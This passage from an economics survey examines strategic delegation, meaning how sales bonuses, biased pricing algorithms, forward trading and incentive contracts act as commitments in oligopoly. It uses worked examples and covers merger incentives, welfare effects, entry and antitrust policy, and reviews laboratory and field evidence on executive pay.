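| Owners who distort, out of ten | Cut by each | Profit of each firm that distorts | Profit of each firm that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 29.8 |
| 1 | 27 | 90 | 9 |
| 2 | 18.6 | 42.8 | 4.3 |
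| 3 | 14.2 | 24.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.5 | – |

When two owners distort, both do better than if nobody distorted. When a third joins them, all three do worse than if nobody distorted, but none would want to stop alone, because her payoff would fall from 24.9 to 4.3. Experiments that vary the number of firms therefore need to distinguish it from the number of firms able to commit.

The lone committer in the ten-firm market produces 30 of the 57 units, so her firm is large even if it looked small before the contract. The model allows this because it lets every firm produce any amount at a cost of 40 per unit. If she could make no more than 6 units, the best commitment would raise her profit only from 29.8 to 32.4. She would then be close to Cournot's tiny producer, who cannot move the price enough for anybody to respond. In an industry where capacity takes years to build, I therefore expect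 the number of firms to be a better guide to the distortion than these formulas suggest, because of limited capacity rather than competition between owners.

### When the managers take turns

The order in which managers act also affects how many firms distort, and by how much. When two firms' managers move in turn under public contracts, only the owner whose manager moves second gives a sales bonus. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos show that with any number of firms, every owner distorts except the one whose manager moves first, and the later a manager moves, the larger his bonus.

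With three firms and the numbers of the quantity example, their formulas give the following results.

| Manager's turn | Cut in perceived cost | Output | Profit | Profit if no owner distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 13.3 | 44 | 225 |
| Second | 6.7 | 20 | 67 | 113 |
| Third | 20 | 23.3 | 78 | 56 |

A sales bonus depresses the price less when it goes to a manager who moves late, because every manager who moves before him knows about it and produces less. With three firms, a cut of 8 in a manager's perceived cost lowers the price by 4 if he moves first, by 2 if he moves second, and by only 1 if he moves third. Sales incentives therefore cost the least for the owner whose manager moves last.

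The last owner earns 78 when every owner delegates, compared with 56 when nobody does. With identical firms and simultaneous moves, by contrast, every owner loses from delegation. But with three or more firms, even the last owner earns less than she would if the managers moved simultaneously, which in this example would bring each firm 108. The price is also lower than it would be with simultaneous moves, at 43.3 instead of 46.

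Adding firms affects the last owner much as it affects owners in the simultaneous game. Her cut is 20 with two or three firms and 16.8 with four.

### More firms in the price game

In Berman and Heller's two-firm price example, the algorithms estimated a loss of 0.6 units of sales, while the true figure, allowing for the rival's reaction, was 1. The effect of adding more competitors depends on how they affect demand for existing products.

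One possibility is that they share out a fixed amount of switching. Suppose each firm sells

20 − own price + 0.8 × average price of its rivals

units, again at no cost. With accurate estimates, the price is then 16.7 and the profit 277.8 for any number of firms. The biases that are best responses to each other are as follows.

| Number of firms | Estimated loss of sales (true loss 1) | Price | Profit of each firm |
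|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 25.0 | 375.0 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 20.7 | 328.4 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 19.3 | 311.5 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 17.5 | 288.9 |

When one of ten firms raises its price, the average price that each rival responds to hardly changes. The rivals raise their own prices only slightly, so an algorithm that allows for their reaction is nearly the same as an accurate one.

Alternatively, each newcomer may sell a close substitute and add to the total amount of switching. If a firm sells 20 − own price + 0.2 × the sum of its rivals' prices, the underestimate grows from 2 per cent with two firms to 5 per cent with three, 8 per cent with four and 13 per cent with five. The rivals' combined reaction determines the bias, and having more rivals can weaken or strengthen that reaction. Counting the sellers on a price comparison site would therefore be of little use in predicting how biased their software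 is.

The advertising example has the same mathematics as the quantity game, and the bias follows the earlier pattern. The algorithms overestimate the effect of an advert by 43 per cent with two or three firms, 36 per cent with four and 15 per cent with ten.

### Large double auctions

Economists have worked out precise rates at which distortion fades as a market grows, but for a different setting, the double auction. Each buyer states the most he will pay, each seller states the least she will accept, and the auction sets the price that balances supply and demand. Each trader knows only her own true value. A buyer who understates his value may lower the price a little, but he risks missing a worthwhile trade.

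Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, studied such an auction with m buyers and m sellers. They proved that in every equilibrium, traders' misreports are O(1/m) and the resulting inefficiency, measured by lost gains from trade, is O(1/m²). This means that for large m, these quantities are at most some constant times 1/m and 1/m². If the number of traders on each side goes from 10 to 100, the upper bound on misreporting falls by a factor of 10 and the upper bound on lost gains from trade by a factor of 100.

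The loss shrinks faster than the misreports do. A small misreport prevents a trade only when the buyer values the good at barely more than the seller does, so little is lost when that trade fails. Halving the misreports roughly halves both the share of worthwhile trades that fail and the average loss from each, which cuts the total loss to about a quarter.

An earlier version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* compares this with two other ways of organising the market.

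| Rule for setting the price | Inefficiency | Fall in the limit when m goes from 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction | O(1/m²) | 100-fold |
| Dual price, with buyers and sellers facing different prices | O(1/m) | 10-fold |
| Fixed price | O(1/√m) | about 3-fold |

With a fixed price, nobody can gain by misreporting, because the price does not depend on anyone's report. But of the three mechanisms, it approaches efficiency most slowly as the number of traders grows. If 100 buyers and 100 sellers each have an even chance of finding the price acceptable, one side will typically have about six more willing traders than the other, and those six cannot trade. The double auction leaves some misreporting, but its price adjusts to the traders who turn up, so a market designer who only wanted to eliminate strategic behaviour would choose the less efficient rule.

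Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, had earlier studied a version whose price rule gives only buyers a reason to misreport, and found that competition makes their bids more honest as the market grows. Both results assume that traders' values are independent, but traders in a financial market often want an asset for related reasons. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2018), in *Price Discovery*, cite later proofs of convergence by Cripps and Swinkels for correlated values and by Reny and Perry for traders whose values depend on each other's information. Those proofs apply to large numbers of traders and include no worked examples, a gap the three researchers aim to fill with a computable model.

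These rates do not carry over directly to sales bonuses and biased algorithms. A trader in a double auction bids at the same time as everyone else, so nobody can react to her bid. Her misreport is the best she can do given the other bids, whereas a biased contract is worthwhile only because rivals respond to it. She is more like a Cournot firm that holds back output to keep the price up. That firm's margin of d/(n + 1) also shrinks roughly as 1/n. When every owner can commit, the margin shrinks much faster, roughly as 1/n², even though the cut in perceived cost falls only as 1/n. So when many firms compete on quantity, a fair amount of distortion can remain even after the price is very close to cost.

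### Mergers between firms that delegate

Firms can also reduce their number by merging. Without delegation, merging often lowers their combined profit under quantity competition. If two of three identical firms merge and save no costs, the merged firm produces less than the two did, and the third firm expands. In the quantity example, the two firms earned 225 each, or 450 together, but the merged firm earns only 400. Salant and colleagues first pointed out this problem in 1983.

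Delegation reverses the result by making the merger profitable. Two of three distorting firms earn 108 each, 216 together, before they merge and 288 afterward. *Horizontal mergers and delegation* (Ziss, 2001) shows that delegation significantly increases the profitability of mergers in general. According to *Managerial delegation and merger incentives* (Straume, 2003), Ziss explained this by the profit that the merging firms give up on the units they stop making.

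| | Without delegation | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Combined output before and after the merger | 30, then 20 | 36, then 24 |
| Margin before the merger | 15 | 6 |
| Profit given up on units no longer made | 10 × 15 = 150 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| Rise in price | 5 | 6 |
| Gain on units still made | 20 × 5 = 100 | 24 × 6 = 144 |
| Net effect | −50 | +72 |

Sales bonuses have already squeezed the margin to 6, so giving up sales costs little.

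The effect weakens as the number of firms grows, but it does not vanish. With delegation, a merger of two firms is still profitable in a market of four but not in a market of five, and larger markets require more firms to join. In *Delegation and Mergers in Oligopoly* (1999), López Cuñat and González-Maestre found that delegation greatly reduces the fraction of firms that must merge for the merger to be profitable. In their example of ten firms competing on quantity, nine must merge without delegation and six with it.

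Sales bonuses lower prices when the number of firms is fixed, but they can raise prices by making more mergers profitable. Suppose there are five firms, and the authorities permit any merger that leaves at least two. Without sales bonuses, no permitted merger raises the merging firms' profit, so all five stay independent and the price is 50. If all five owners give their managers sales bonuses, the price is initially 42.3. But three of the firms can then raise their combined profit from 80 to 108 by merging. That leaves three firms, and two of them can also gain by merging. The final price is 52, higher than the 50 customers would pay without sales bonuses.

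When three of the five firms merge, each of the two outsiders sees its profit rise from about 27 to 108, as much as the three merged firms earn together. Every owner would therefore rather let others merge, and some may hold out. However, Ziss finds that delegation cannot reduce the set of mergers that arise when firms decide for themselves whether to merge.

Delegation also makes a profitable merger weaker evidence of lower costs. If small firms can gain from merging only when it cuts their costs, an authority can infer from their merger that savings exist and may outweigh the harm to competition. Ziss finds that delegation lowers the maximum market share at which a profitable merger is sure to raise welfare, so the authority can rely on this inference less often.

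Straume studied which firms merge when their costs differ. In the model, three firms have evenly spaced unit costs, the owners bargain over who merges with whom, and the authorities rule out a monopoly. A merged firm moves all its production to its cheaper plant. When several mergers are profitable, the one that yields the highest total industry profit prevails, because an owner who would be left out can offer one of the others a better deal.

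In an example with three firms, costs are 40, 45 and 50. Without delegation, the highest-cost firm merges with one of the others, and the plant with a cost of 50 closes. With delegation, the two lowest-cost firms merge instead. Sales bonuses widen the gap between efficient and inefficient firms, so these two are each other's most serious competitors and gain the most by no longer competing. After their merger, the industry earns 584 and the price is 56. If the highest-cost plant had closed instead, the industry would have earned 554 and the price would have been 54. Straume finds that when cost differences are this large, the owners choose the worst of the possible outcomes for society, leaving the highest-cost firm as the merged firm's only competitor.

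## Who gains and who loses

When every owner rewards sales, the owners earn less but their customers pay lower prices. Economists weigh the two effects using total surplus, which is the firms' profits plus consumer surplus. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that customers would have paid for what they buy and what they actually pay.

### Adding up the two examples

In the quantity example, the price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold, so customers who buy Q units get a surplus of Q²/2, the area of the triangle between the demand line and the price. Distortion raises their purchases from 40 units to 48, which raises their surplus from 40²/2 = 800 to 48²/2 = 1,152.

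In the price example, if both firms charge p, each sells 43 − p units. The consumer surplus triangle has a height of 43 − p and a base of 2(43 − p), so its area is (43 − p)². Distortion raises the price from 21 to 22, which reduces consumer surplus from 22² = 484 to 21² = 441.

| | Quantities, no distortion | Quantities, both distort | Prices, no distortion | Prices, both distort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
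| Consumer surplus | 800 | 1,152 | 484 | 441 |
| Total profit | 2 × 400 = 800 | 2 × 288 = 576 | 2 × 242 = 484 | 2 × 252 = 504 |
| Total surplus | 1,600 | 1,728 | 968 | 945 |
| Total surplus if price equals cost | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,089 | 1,089 |

Most of the gains and losses are transfers between customers and firms. When the price falls from 60 to 52, customers save 320 on the 40 units they were already buying, and the firms lose the same 320. The 8 extra units are worth 56 each on average and cost 40 each, so total surplus rises by 8 × 16 = 128. In the price example, customers pay 42 more for the 42 units they still buy. The firms lose 22 in margins on the 2 units customers no longer buy, and customers lose 1 in surplus on those units. Overall, customers lose 43, firms gain 20, and total surplus falls by 23.

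When n identical firms compete on quantity, the share of possible surplus lost is 1/(n + 1)² without distortion and 1/(n² + 1)² with it. Distortion therefore cuts the loss from 11 per cent to 4 per cent with two firms, and from 6 per cent to 1 per cent with three. *On Welfare Losses Due to Imperfect Competition* (Ritz, 2014) finds that the loss shrinks as 1/n⁴ when managers' pay depends on sales or market share, and that it stays below 5 per cent in many realistic markets, even concentrated ones with unequal firms. *A note on strategic delegation* (Jansen, van Lier and van Witteloostuijn) also finds that market-share pay raises welfare above the Cournot level. In the quantity example, market-share pay brings total surplus to 1,708, slightly less than sales bonuses do.

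### Unequal firms

When firms with biased managers compete on quantity, a firm can sometimes gain as well as the customers. *Our product is unique* (Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo, 2021) studies owners who hire managers with an exaggerated idea of how different their product is from the rival's. Such a manager worries less about the rival's output and produces more. If one product is better and the two are close substitutes, the maker of the better product can gain even though both owners hire such managers. In an example consistent with the paper's formulas, where customers would pay 10 per cent more for the first unit of the better product, its maker's profit rises by about 5 per cent and the rival's falls by about a third.

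When firms have unequal costs, a cost cut by one of them can reduce total surplus. Suppose firm 1 in the quantity example has a unit cost of 40 and firm 2 cuts its own from 60 to 55. Without distortion, total surplus rises from 1,311 to 1,338. With distortion, it falls from 1,600 to 1,548, because firm 2 produced nothing before the cut and now produces 6 units, each of which costs 15 more than it would at firm 1. Industry output grows by only 2 units, too little to offset the higher cost. *Managerial delegation and welfare effects of cost reductions* proves that sales bonuses make such a loss more likely when an inefficient firm cuts its costs, and also widen the range of costs at which a firm leaves the market.

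Distortion still raises total surplus at either cost, partly because it moves production to the cheaper firm.

### When distortion lowers total surplus

Biased positions that soften price competition lower total surplus, and biased algorithms can do more damage than biased pay. In Berman and Heller's two-firm example, biased algorithms raise prices from 16.7 to 25. Customers lose 264 and firms gain 194, so total surplus falls by 69.

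The same kind of contract can raise or lower total surplus, depending on how the firms compete. Suppose demand and costs are the same as in the quantity example, and owners reward managers for their own firm's profit plus or minus some multiple of the rival's. If managers choose quantities, the contracts lower the price from 60 to 55 and add 87.5 to total surplus. If managers choose prices and the products are nearly identical, the contracts raise the price from about 40 to about 55 and reduce total surplus by about 112.5.

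Delbono and Lambertini (2020), in *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance*, compared the second case with ordinary tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high because they fear a price war. In the price example, contracts of this kind lead to a price of 22.375. Unbiased firms could hold the same price by threatening to return permanently to 21, provided that they value next period's profit at 14 per cent or more of today's. This minimum rises towards 50 per cent as the products become identical. Firms that value future profit too little to sustain tacit collusion could use the contracts instead, without any agreement between them. Full collusion is worse for customers. In the quantity example, contracts that punish any departure from the cartel output would cut total surplus from 1,600 to 1,350.

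Delegation can also harm customers when firms compete on quantity. *The endogeneous choice of delegation in a duopoly with outsourcing* (Fanti and Scrimitore, 2017) examines a firm that sells an essential input to its own competitor, as railway and telephone network operators do. The firm's owner penalises her manager for sales, so that the competitor expands and buys more of the input. Both firms earn more than they would without delegation. Applying the paper's formulas to moderately similar products with equal costs gives a loss of about 10 per cent in customer surplus and about 2 per cent in total surplus.

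A biased position can also keep out a useful competitor, as when a seller of predictions biases its model so that a challenger's model would add little. In the earlier example with an entry cost of 14, the customer is 33.5 worse off than if the incumbent sold its best model and the challenger entered. The incumbent gains almost all of that amount, and total surplus falls by only 1.

The remaining danger is that the extra output does harm. Suppose each unit in the quantity example causes pollution that costs the neighbours 20. The efficient output is then 40 units, where the price of 60 covers both the production cost and the damage. Two undistorted firms already produce that amount. Sales bonuses push output to 48, and total surplus after subtracting the damage falls from 800 to 768. In this example, the bonuses reduce surplus net of damage whenever the damage exceeds 16 per unit, which is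 the average gain from the extra units before damage is counted.

The textbook remedy, a tax equal to the damage of 20, would not help in this case. It would cut the distorting firms' output to 32 units, as far below the efficient level as their untaxed output is above it. A tax of 10 would bring them to the efficient output of 40. Without distortion the best tax would be zero, so a regulator setting the tax needs to know something about how the firms pay their managers.

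The extra activity may also be pure waste. In the advertising example, biased algorithms lead the two firms to buy 48 adverts instead of 40, and their combined profit falls by 224. If the adverts merely move customers from one seller to the other, the firms' loss brings no gain to anyone else. *Symmetric Cournot oligopoly and economic welfare* (Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzumura, 1993) finds that firms that use cost-cutting research to gain an advantage over rivals have a similar incentive to invest more than is good for society.

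### When firms can enter or leave

These comparisons hold the number of firms fixed, but a firm that foresees lower profits may not enter. Suppose each firm in the quantity example must first pay an entry cost, and firms enter as long as they can recover it. After entry, the owners choose their managers' contracts.

| Entry cost | Do owners distort? | Firms | Price | Consumer surplus | Profits after entry costs | Total surplus |
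|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 5 | 50 | 1,250 | 0 | 1,250 |
| 100 | Yes | 3 | 46 | 1,458 | 24 | 1,482 |
| 300 | No | 2 | 60 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 300 | Yes | 1 | 70 | 450 | 600 | 1,050 |

At an entry cost of 100, distortion raises total surplus by 232. The gain would be only 47 if all five firms entered, but two stay out, which saves 200 in entry costs. At an entry cost of 300, the second firm stays out because it would earn only 288, and the remaining firm charges the monopoly price. Total surplus still rises slightly, but customers lose 350.

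Distortion raises total surplus in this kind of market if the number of firms need not be whole. Suppose that demand is linear and that identical firms with constant unit costs enter until profit exactly covers the entry cost F. An undistorted firm with a margin of m sells m units, so m² = F and its margin is √F. A distorting firm with a margin of m sells n × m units, where n is the number of firms, so n × m² = F and its margin is only √(F/n). The price is therefore lower whenever more than one firm remains, and consumer surplus is higher. Total surplus rises by the same amount because profits just cover the entry costs. The last row of the table shows a monopoly because an entry cost of 300 would support only about 1.96 distorting firms, so a second firm does not enter.

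A stronger form of commitment can reverse this. Corchón and González-Maestre (1994), in *On the competitive effects of divisionalization*, studied firms that commit to high output by splitting into competing divisions. In the quantity example, a firm facing a single rival does best with two divisions. The rival then wants three, the first firm wants four, and the price falls towards cost. A second firm that foresees this will stay out even if entry costs almost nothing. Corchón and González-Maestre found that only a few firms survive, and sometimes only one, however many could have entered. In the example, a sole survivor charges 70 and total surplus is about 1,350, compared with close to 1,800 under ordinary Cournot competition with a tiny entry cost.

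Studies of quantity competition usually find that too many firms enter the market, a result that Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzumura trace to papers from 1986 and 1987. A new firm takes some of its sales from existing firms, so its profit is larger than what it adds to society.

*Managerial Delegation, Cost Asymmetry and Social Efficiency of Entry* (Mukherjee and Tsai, 2014) reaches the opposite conclusion for firms with unequal costs and strategic delegation, unless economies of scale are large. To see how this can happen in the quantity example, suppose a monopolist has a unit cost of 40, and a possible entrant has a unit cost of 50 and would have to pay 100 to enter.

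| | Entrant's profit before the entry cost | Rise in total surplus before the entry cost | Monopolist's output before and after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 178 | 44 | 30, then 23.3 |
| Both owners distort | 72 | 202 | 30, then 32 |

Without distortion, the entrant comes in and society loses 56. If both owners would distort, the entrant stays out, even though its entry would have been worth 102 to society and the established firm would have expanded rather than lost business. But if two identical firms are already distorting, a third would earn 108 and add only 54 to total surplus.

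Softer competition does not necessarily attract more firms. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Free entry in a Cournot market with overlapping ownership*, studied firms whose shareholders also own parts of their competitors. Such firms care about their rivals' profits, much as a manager does if his contract rewards him for them, so they are reluctant to enter the market as well as to compete in it. In most cases, more overlap lowers welfare and leaves too few firms. The main exception is an industry where economies of scale are so large that having fewer firms cuts costs substantially.

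### Whose welfare counts

In the quantity example, the bonuses leave the owners worse off and the customers better off. An authority that gives both groups equal weight would favor the bonuses, because the customers gain more than the owners lose. If both firms export everything they make, their home countries together lose 224, as with mutual export subsidies, while the importing country gains 352.

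Ownership matters within a country too. Suppose the entry cost is 100, as in the first half of the table, but one firm commits to an output before any other decides whether to enter. Its most profitable output is just over 40 units, which leaves a newcomer too little demand to recover its entry cost. Compared with the five undistorted firms, the price rises from 50 to about 60 and customers lose about 450, while the leader earns about 700. Total surplus in the country rises by about 250 if the leader's owners live there, but falls by about 450 if they live abroad.

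Mukherjee (2010), in *Social efficiency of entry with market leaders*, finds that free entry behind a quantity leader may be excessive or insufficient, depending on whether the leader is domestic or foreign, how its costs compare with the followers', and whether there are economies of scale. In *Endogenous Market Structures and Welfare*, Etro shows that an aggressive quantity leader can help customers even when other firms are free to enter. It does so if the percentage gain in customers' utility from consuming 1 per cent more shrinks as they consume more.

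### What competition authorities can do

A ban on all pay that departs from profit would remove the sales bonuses that lower prices as well as the penalties that raise them. Regulators would do better to look at the sign of the incentive. Delbono and Lambertini argue that a positive weight on a rival's profit should attract the attention of antitrust agencies. They also suggest watching capacity, because managers whose contracts make them compete harder can be expected to add it, while managers whose contracts soften price competition would leave some idle or dismantle it. This seems a useful check, although a firm may also leave capacity idle because demand has fallen.

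If rivals can react to managers' contracts only when firms publish them, requiring publication raises total surplus by 128 in the quantity example and lowers it by 23 in the price example.

For forward trading, an authority can check whether a producer is selling or buying, since selling forward lowers prices and buying forward raises them. Ritz notes that his low estimates of welfare loss also apply to forward trading in electricity markets. Authorities could also require producers to sell forward, which would lower prices even if rivals could not see each other's positions. In the quantity example, requiring each firm to sell 20 units forward would lower the price to 46.7. But each firm would then earn only 178, so neither would have built a plant that cost 200.

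Pricing software is harder to judge. In Berman and Heller's example, showing both firms the correct estimate could return 264 to their customers, but only if the firms had not chosen the bias on purpose. An authority might instead look at the settings that make an algorithm work as a commitment. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) analyses one such setting, the algorithm's learning speed, as a form of strategic delegation. Another is whether a manager can overrule the software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that letting managers override a collusive algorithm may lower prices among the firms that use it. It might also make firms more willing to adopt the algorithm, which would push prices up.

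Authorities can also act on the market itself. In their working paper *Managerial incentives and social efficiency of entry*, Mukherjee and Tsai advise encouraging entry where costs differ and economies of scale are not large. Straume concludes that delegation increases the need for merger control because it makes harmful mergers more likely. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg point out that where a market would have only one outcome even if the firms shared a coordinator, a regulator can rely on that outcome without finding every contract or algorithm the firms might use.

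## What experiments and field data show

A ban on sales bonuses would hurt customers only if owners use the bonuses to make rivals cut output and the rivals do so. Either condition can hold without the other. A board may pay for sales to motivate its manager, and the rival may still cut output. Or a board may try to influence a rival that takes no notice. Experimenters can rule out other motives by creating a market in which a bonus has no other use, but field data come from real firms, where one contract usually serves several purposes.

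### Owners and managers in the laboratory

Huck and colleagues recruited 72 students in Berlin and made each of them an owner or a manager. Pairs of firms competed for 15 "years" in a market with almost the same profits as the quantity example. Each year, each owner chose between a plain profit contract and one with a bonus of 12 per unit. After everyone saw the choices, the managers picked 16, 20, 24 or 28 units. The managers faced no risk and had no effort to hide, and their pay did not come out of the owners' profits. An owner could therefore gain from the bonus only through its effect on output.

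The theory predicts that every owner will choose the bonus. In the three versions of the experiment, owners chose it 18, 16 and 27 per cent of the time. In the two versions where managers made four decisions a year, owners chose the bonus less often as they gained experience. In one of these, no owner chose it in the last five years, even though the firms met a new opponent every year.

The managers' behaviour explains why. The table shows the average output of each firm.

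| Contracts | Predicted | Same opponent throughout | New opponent and one decision each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 20 / 20 | 18.7 / 18.7 | 21.1 / 21.1 |
| One plain, one with a bonus | 16 / 28 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 20.6 / 26.3 |
| Both with a bonus | 24 / 24 | 24.6 / 24.6 | 25.4 / 25.4 |

In theory, a manager paid only on profit should cut output when he sees that his rival has a bonus. When managers faced the same opponent throughout, they raised output instead. An owner who alone paid the bonus earned 293 on average, compared with roughly 420 when neither owner paid it. Paying on profit alone was the better choice whatever the other owner did, so the owners no longer faced a prisoner's dilemma.

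Huck and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of earning less than the other side. Punishing the other firm also cost the plain manager's firm little. His best response to 24.3 units would have been about 18. By making 23, he reduced his own firm's profit by about 8 per cent and the other firm's by almost 30 per cent.

It is less clear that managers of large companies would pay to punish a competitor for having a better contract. The experiment also offered only two contracts, and both owners paid the bonus in 13 of the 270 market-years. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with unequal costs, which would make some inequality unavoidable, so managers might resent it less.

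A later experiment was kinder to the theory, at least for quantities. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, had 180 participants at Tilburg University. Each owner chose a weight w between 0 and 2, and her agent's reward was

w × own owner's payoff + (1 − w) × other owner's payoff.

A weight above 1 makes the agent aggressive because it subtracts the other owner's payoff, while a weight below 1 makes him considerate. The ten sessions were split evenly between strategic substitutes and strategic complements.

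| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted weight | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Average weight chosen | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| Equilibrium weight given how agents actually behaved | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| Predicted payoff of each owner | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Predicted payoff if neither owner distorts | 73.5 | 44.4 |
| Average payoff of the owners | 64.5 | 44.6 |

With substitutes, the average weight owners chose was almost exactly as predicted. With complements, the theory predicts that owners will make their agents considerate, but on average they made them aggressive. The average weight was 0.2 higher with substitutes than with complements, compared with a predicted difference of 0.8. The 0.2 difference is the best evidence of a strategic motive, because a simple wish to beat the other side would raise the weight in both games. Some owners may well have had that wish, since the most common choice with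 substitutes was 2, the most aggressive weight available.

The agents followed their own instructions closely but reacted little to their rivals' instructions. With substitutes, raising an owner's weight by 1 raised her own agent's choice by about 1.4, close to what the model predicts near the average weight. It lowered the rival agent's choice by only 0.11, whereas the model predicts about 0.37. Owners benefit from distortion only through the rival's reaction, so they distorted more than was good for them. With complements, the agents were already more cooperative than their incentives implied, so owners had little reason to make them even more cooperative.

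Potters and Yang also saw agents in weak positions punish aggressive ones, but not enough to make aggressive incentives a clear mistake. They cite a third experiment, by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues (2016), in which owners made quantity-setting managers more aggressive by rewarding them for a competitor's lower profit. On balance, the laboratory evidence therefore favours the prediction for quantities, but it is thin, since Potters and Yang had only five independent sessions for each game.

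### Delegates in bargaining

In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of some money, and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found that proposers got a larger share when a delegate acted for them, whether or not they had to use one. Commitment cannot explain this, because the proposer does not use the delegate to bind himself. According to Huck and colleagues, responders may hesitate to punish a greedy proposer when a rejection would also hurt his delegate. Potters and Yang cite later experiments in which people used delegates to avoid blame for unfair offers. Researchers who find gains from delegation in real negotiations would have to rule out these motives before attributing the gains to commitment.

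Delegation by the responder is a better test of commitment. In Koçkesen and Ok's theory, a responder can gain by hiring an agent under a secret contract if the proposer believes the contract is tough. Fershtman and Gneezy found instead that the responder's share fell when her delegation was unobserved, because proposers expected the delegate to accept less generous offers. Koçkesen and Ok had dismissed such a belief as unreasonable, but the proposers seem to have held it.

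People also lie about delegating when nobody can check. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), a proposer could make the decision himself or hand it to a third party, and could send the responder a message saying which he had done. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves but claimed to have delegated it.

Even binding limits may work differently from how the theory assumes. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* studied proposers who set a minimum or maximum on what their agent could offer. Within those limits, the agents treated the boundary much as they treated a non-binding suggestion. Agents thus also learn from a binding limit what their employer would like, and they may respond to that as much as to the restriction itself.

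### Forward markets and additional competitors

In Allaz and Vila's model, one round of forward trading lowers the price as much as squaring the number of firms. Two sellers with a forward market should therefore compete as hard as four without one. Le Coq and Orzen (2002) tested this prediction in *Do Forward Markets Enhance Competition?* Their experiment had 32 markets, each with two or four sellers who stayed together throughout. Some groups sold only on the spot market, and others could first sell forward. Demand was certain, so no seller needed protection against risk. A formula replaced the traders and set the forward price as if they foresaw equilibrium play. Le Coq (2003) describes the design in detail in *Quantity Choices and Market Power in Electricity Markets*.

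Forward trading raised output and lowered prices. Consumer surplus rose by 28 per cent with two sellers, less than the 44 per cent or so that the linear model predicts, and by 67 per cent with four, more than the predicted 38 per cent or so. The model also predicts that giving two sellers a forward market has the same effect as going from two sellers to four without one, but adding sellers was far more effective.

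Experience may weaken the effect further. In a similar experiment by Kujal and Rassenti, inexperienced participants behaved as the theory predicts, like those in Le Coq and Orzen's experiment, but experienced participants mostly avoided the forward market. Markets with two experienced sellers produced nearly the monopoly output, and markets with four produced about the Cournot output. Experienced sellers seem to have learned that competing to sell forward leaves all of them worse off. These results come from markets where the number of forward rounds was fixed in advance. In an experiment where forward trading could keep reopening, output reached the competitive level, and most sales took place in the first few openings.

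Sellers who expect to keep meeting indefinitely have even more reason to hold back. In *Less Is More*, Schubert (2015) studied two-seller markets of this kind, with 24 repeated games and 1,296 observations. Forward contracts softened competition rather than intensifying it as additional competitors would. This fits Liski and Montero's argument that forward sales can support a cartel.

Le Coq also reports a test of Kreps and Scheinkman's model in which experience worked in the same direction. Participants publicly chose capacities and then set prices. The Cournot capacity was 30 units, but beginners playing each other started at about 54 and came down to 38 after ten rounds. Pairs of experienced players began at 37 and ended at 35. Players also tended to choose less capacity against experienced opponents. A visible commitment seems to depend partly on how sensible each side thinks the other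 is, which the standard models leave out.

These results mean that regulators can rely less on forward trading as a substitute for new competitors than Allaz and Vila's formula suggests. Real participants in electricity markets are experienced and compete with each other every day.

### Executive pay

Only a few field studies examine the strategic theory by comparing executive pay across industries. Potters and Yang describe two of them. One, Kedia (2006), sorted industries by whether a firm's marginal profit falls (strategic substitutes) or rises (strategic complements) when its rivals sell more. As the theory predicts, executive pay followed sales more closely, and profit less closely, in industries with strategic substitutes. But boards in those industries may have other reasons to value sales, and pay may itself have shaped how the firms compete.

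Matthew Bloomfield's study comes closer to isolating the strategic motive. In a 2018 draft, he used three comparisons to examine revenue-based pay before and after a rule made firms disclose how they pay executives.

- Revenue-based pay was more common in concentrated industries, where each firm has more influence over its rivals.
- This pattern appeared only after disclosure became compulsory and rivals could see the contracts.
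- It appeared in industries that compete on quantity and not in those that compete on price.

Ordinary motives could explain any one of these findings, but the combination is more persuasive than a simple correlation between sales and pay. Revenue was just as easy to measure before the rule, so ease of measurement would not by itself explain why boards changed their contracts afterward. Boards might have copied each other once they could read each other's contracts, but it is not obvious why they would have done so mainly in concentrated industries where firms compete on quantity. The findings also agree with Katz's point that a contract has little effect on a rival who cannot see it.

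The study still depends on classifying each industry as competing on quantity or on price, which is difficult even for economists who know the industry well. Bloomfield also lacked reliable data on whether boards in price-setting industries encourage their managers to compete less aggressively. So the prediction that failed in the Tilburg laboratory remains largely untested in the field.

Pay that depends on a competitor's performance raises the same problem. *Organizational Design and the Intensity of Rivalry* (Vroom, 2006) cites Aggarwal and Samwick (1999) as documenting that firms use outside benchmarks in executive pay, but a board might use a benchmark either to share risk or to gain a strategic advantage. A board that wants to protect its manager from industry-wide bad luck should subtract rivals' performance whether firms compete on quantity or price. In Miller and Pazgal's model,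 owners subtract the rival's profit under quantity competition but add it under price competition. A positive weight in a price-setting industry would therefore be the strongest evidence of a strategic motive, because risk sharing would not ordinarily explain it.

Ritz looked at car makers and investment banks partly to try to exclude network effects, which would give a firm a direct reason to want more customers but matter little in either industry. At General Motors, the managers themselves had recommended "very aggressive performance targets" to the board's pay committee, and in June 2005 the company's discounts averaged $7,032 per vehicle, compared with $4,022 at Toyota. Ritz calls his evidence suggestive but selective. It shows that companies write market share into pay contracts, but the discounts might equally have come from unused factories or unpopular cars.

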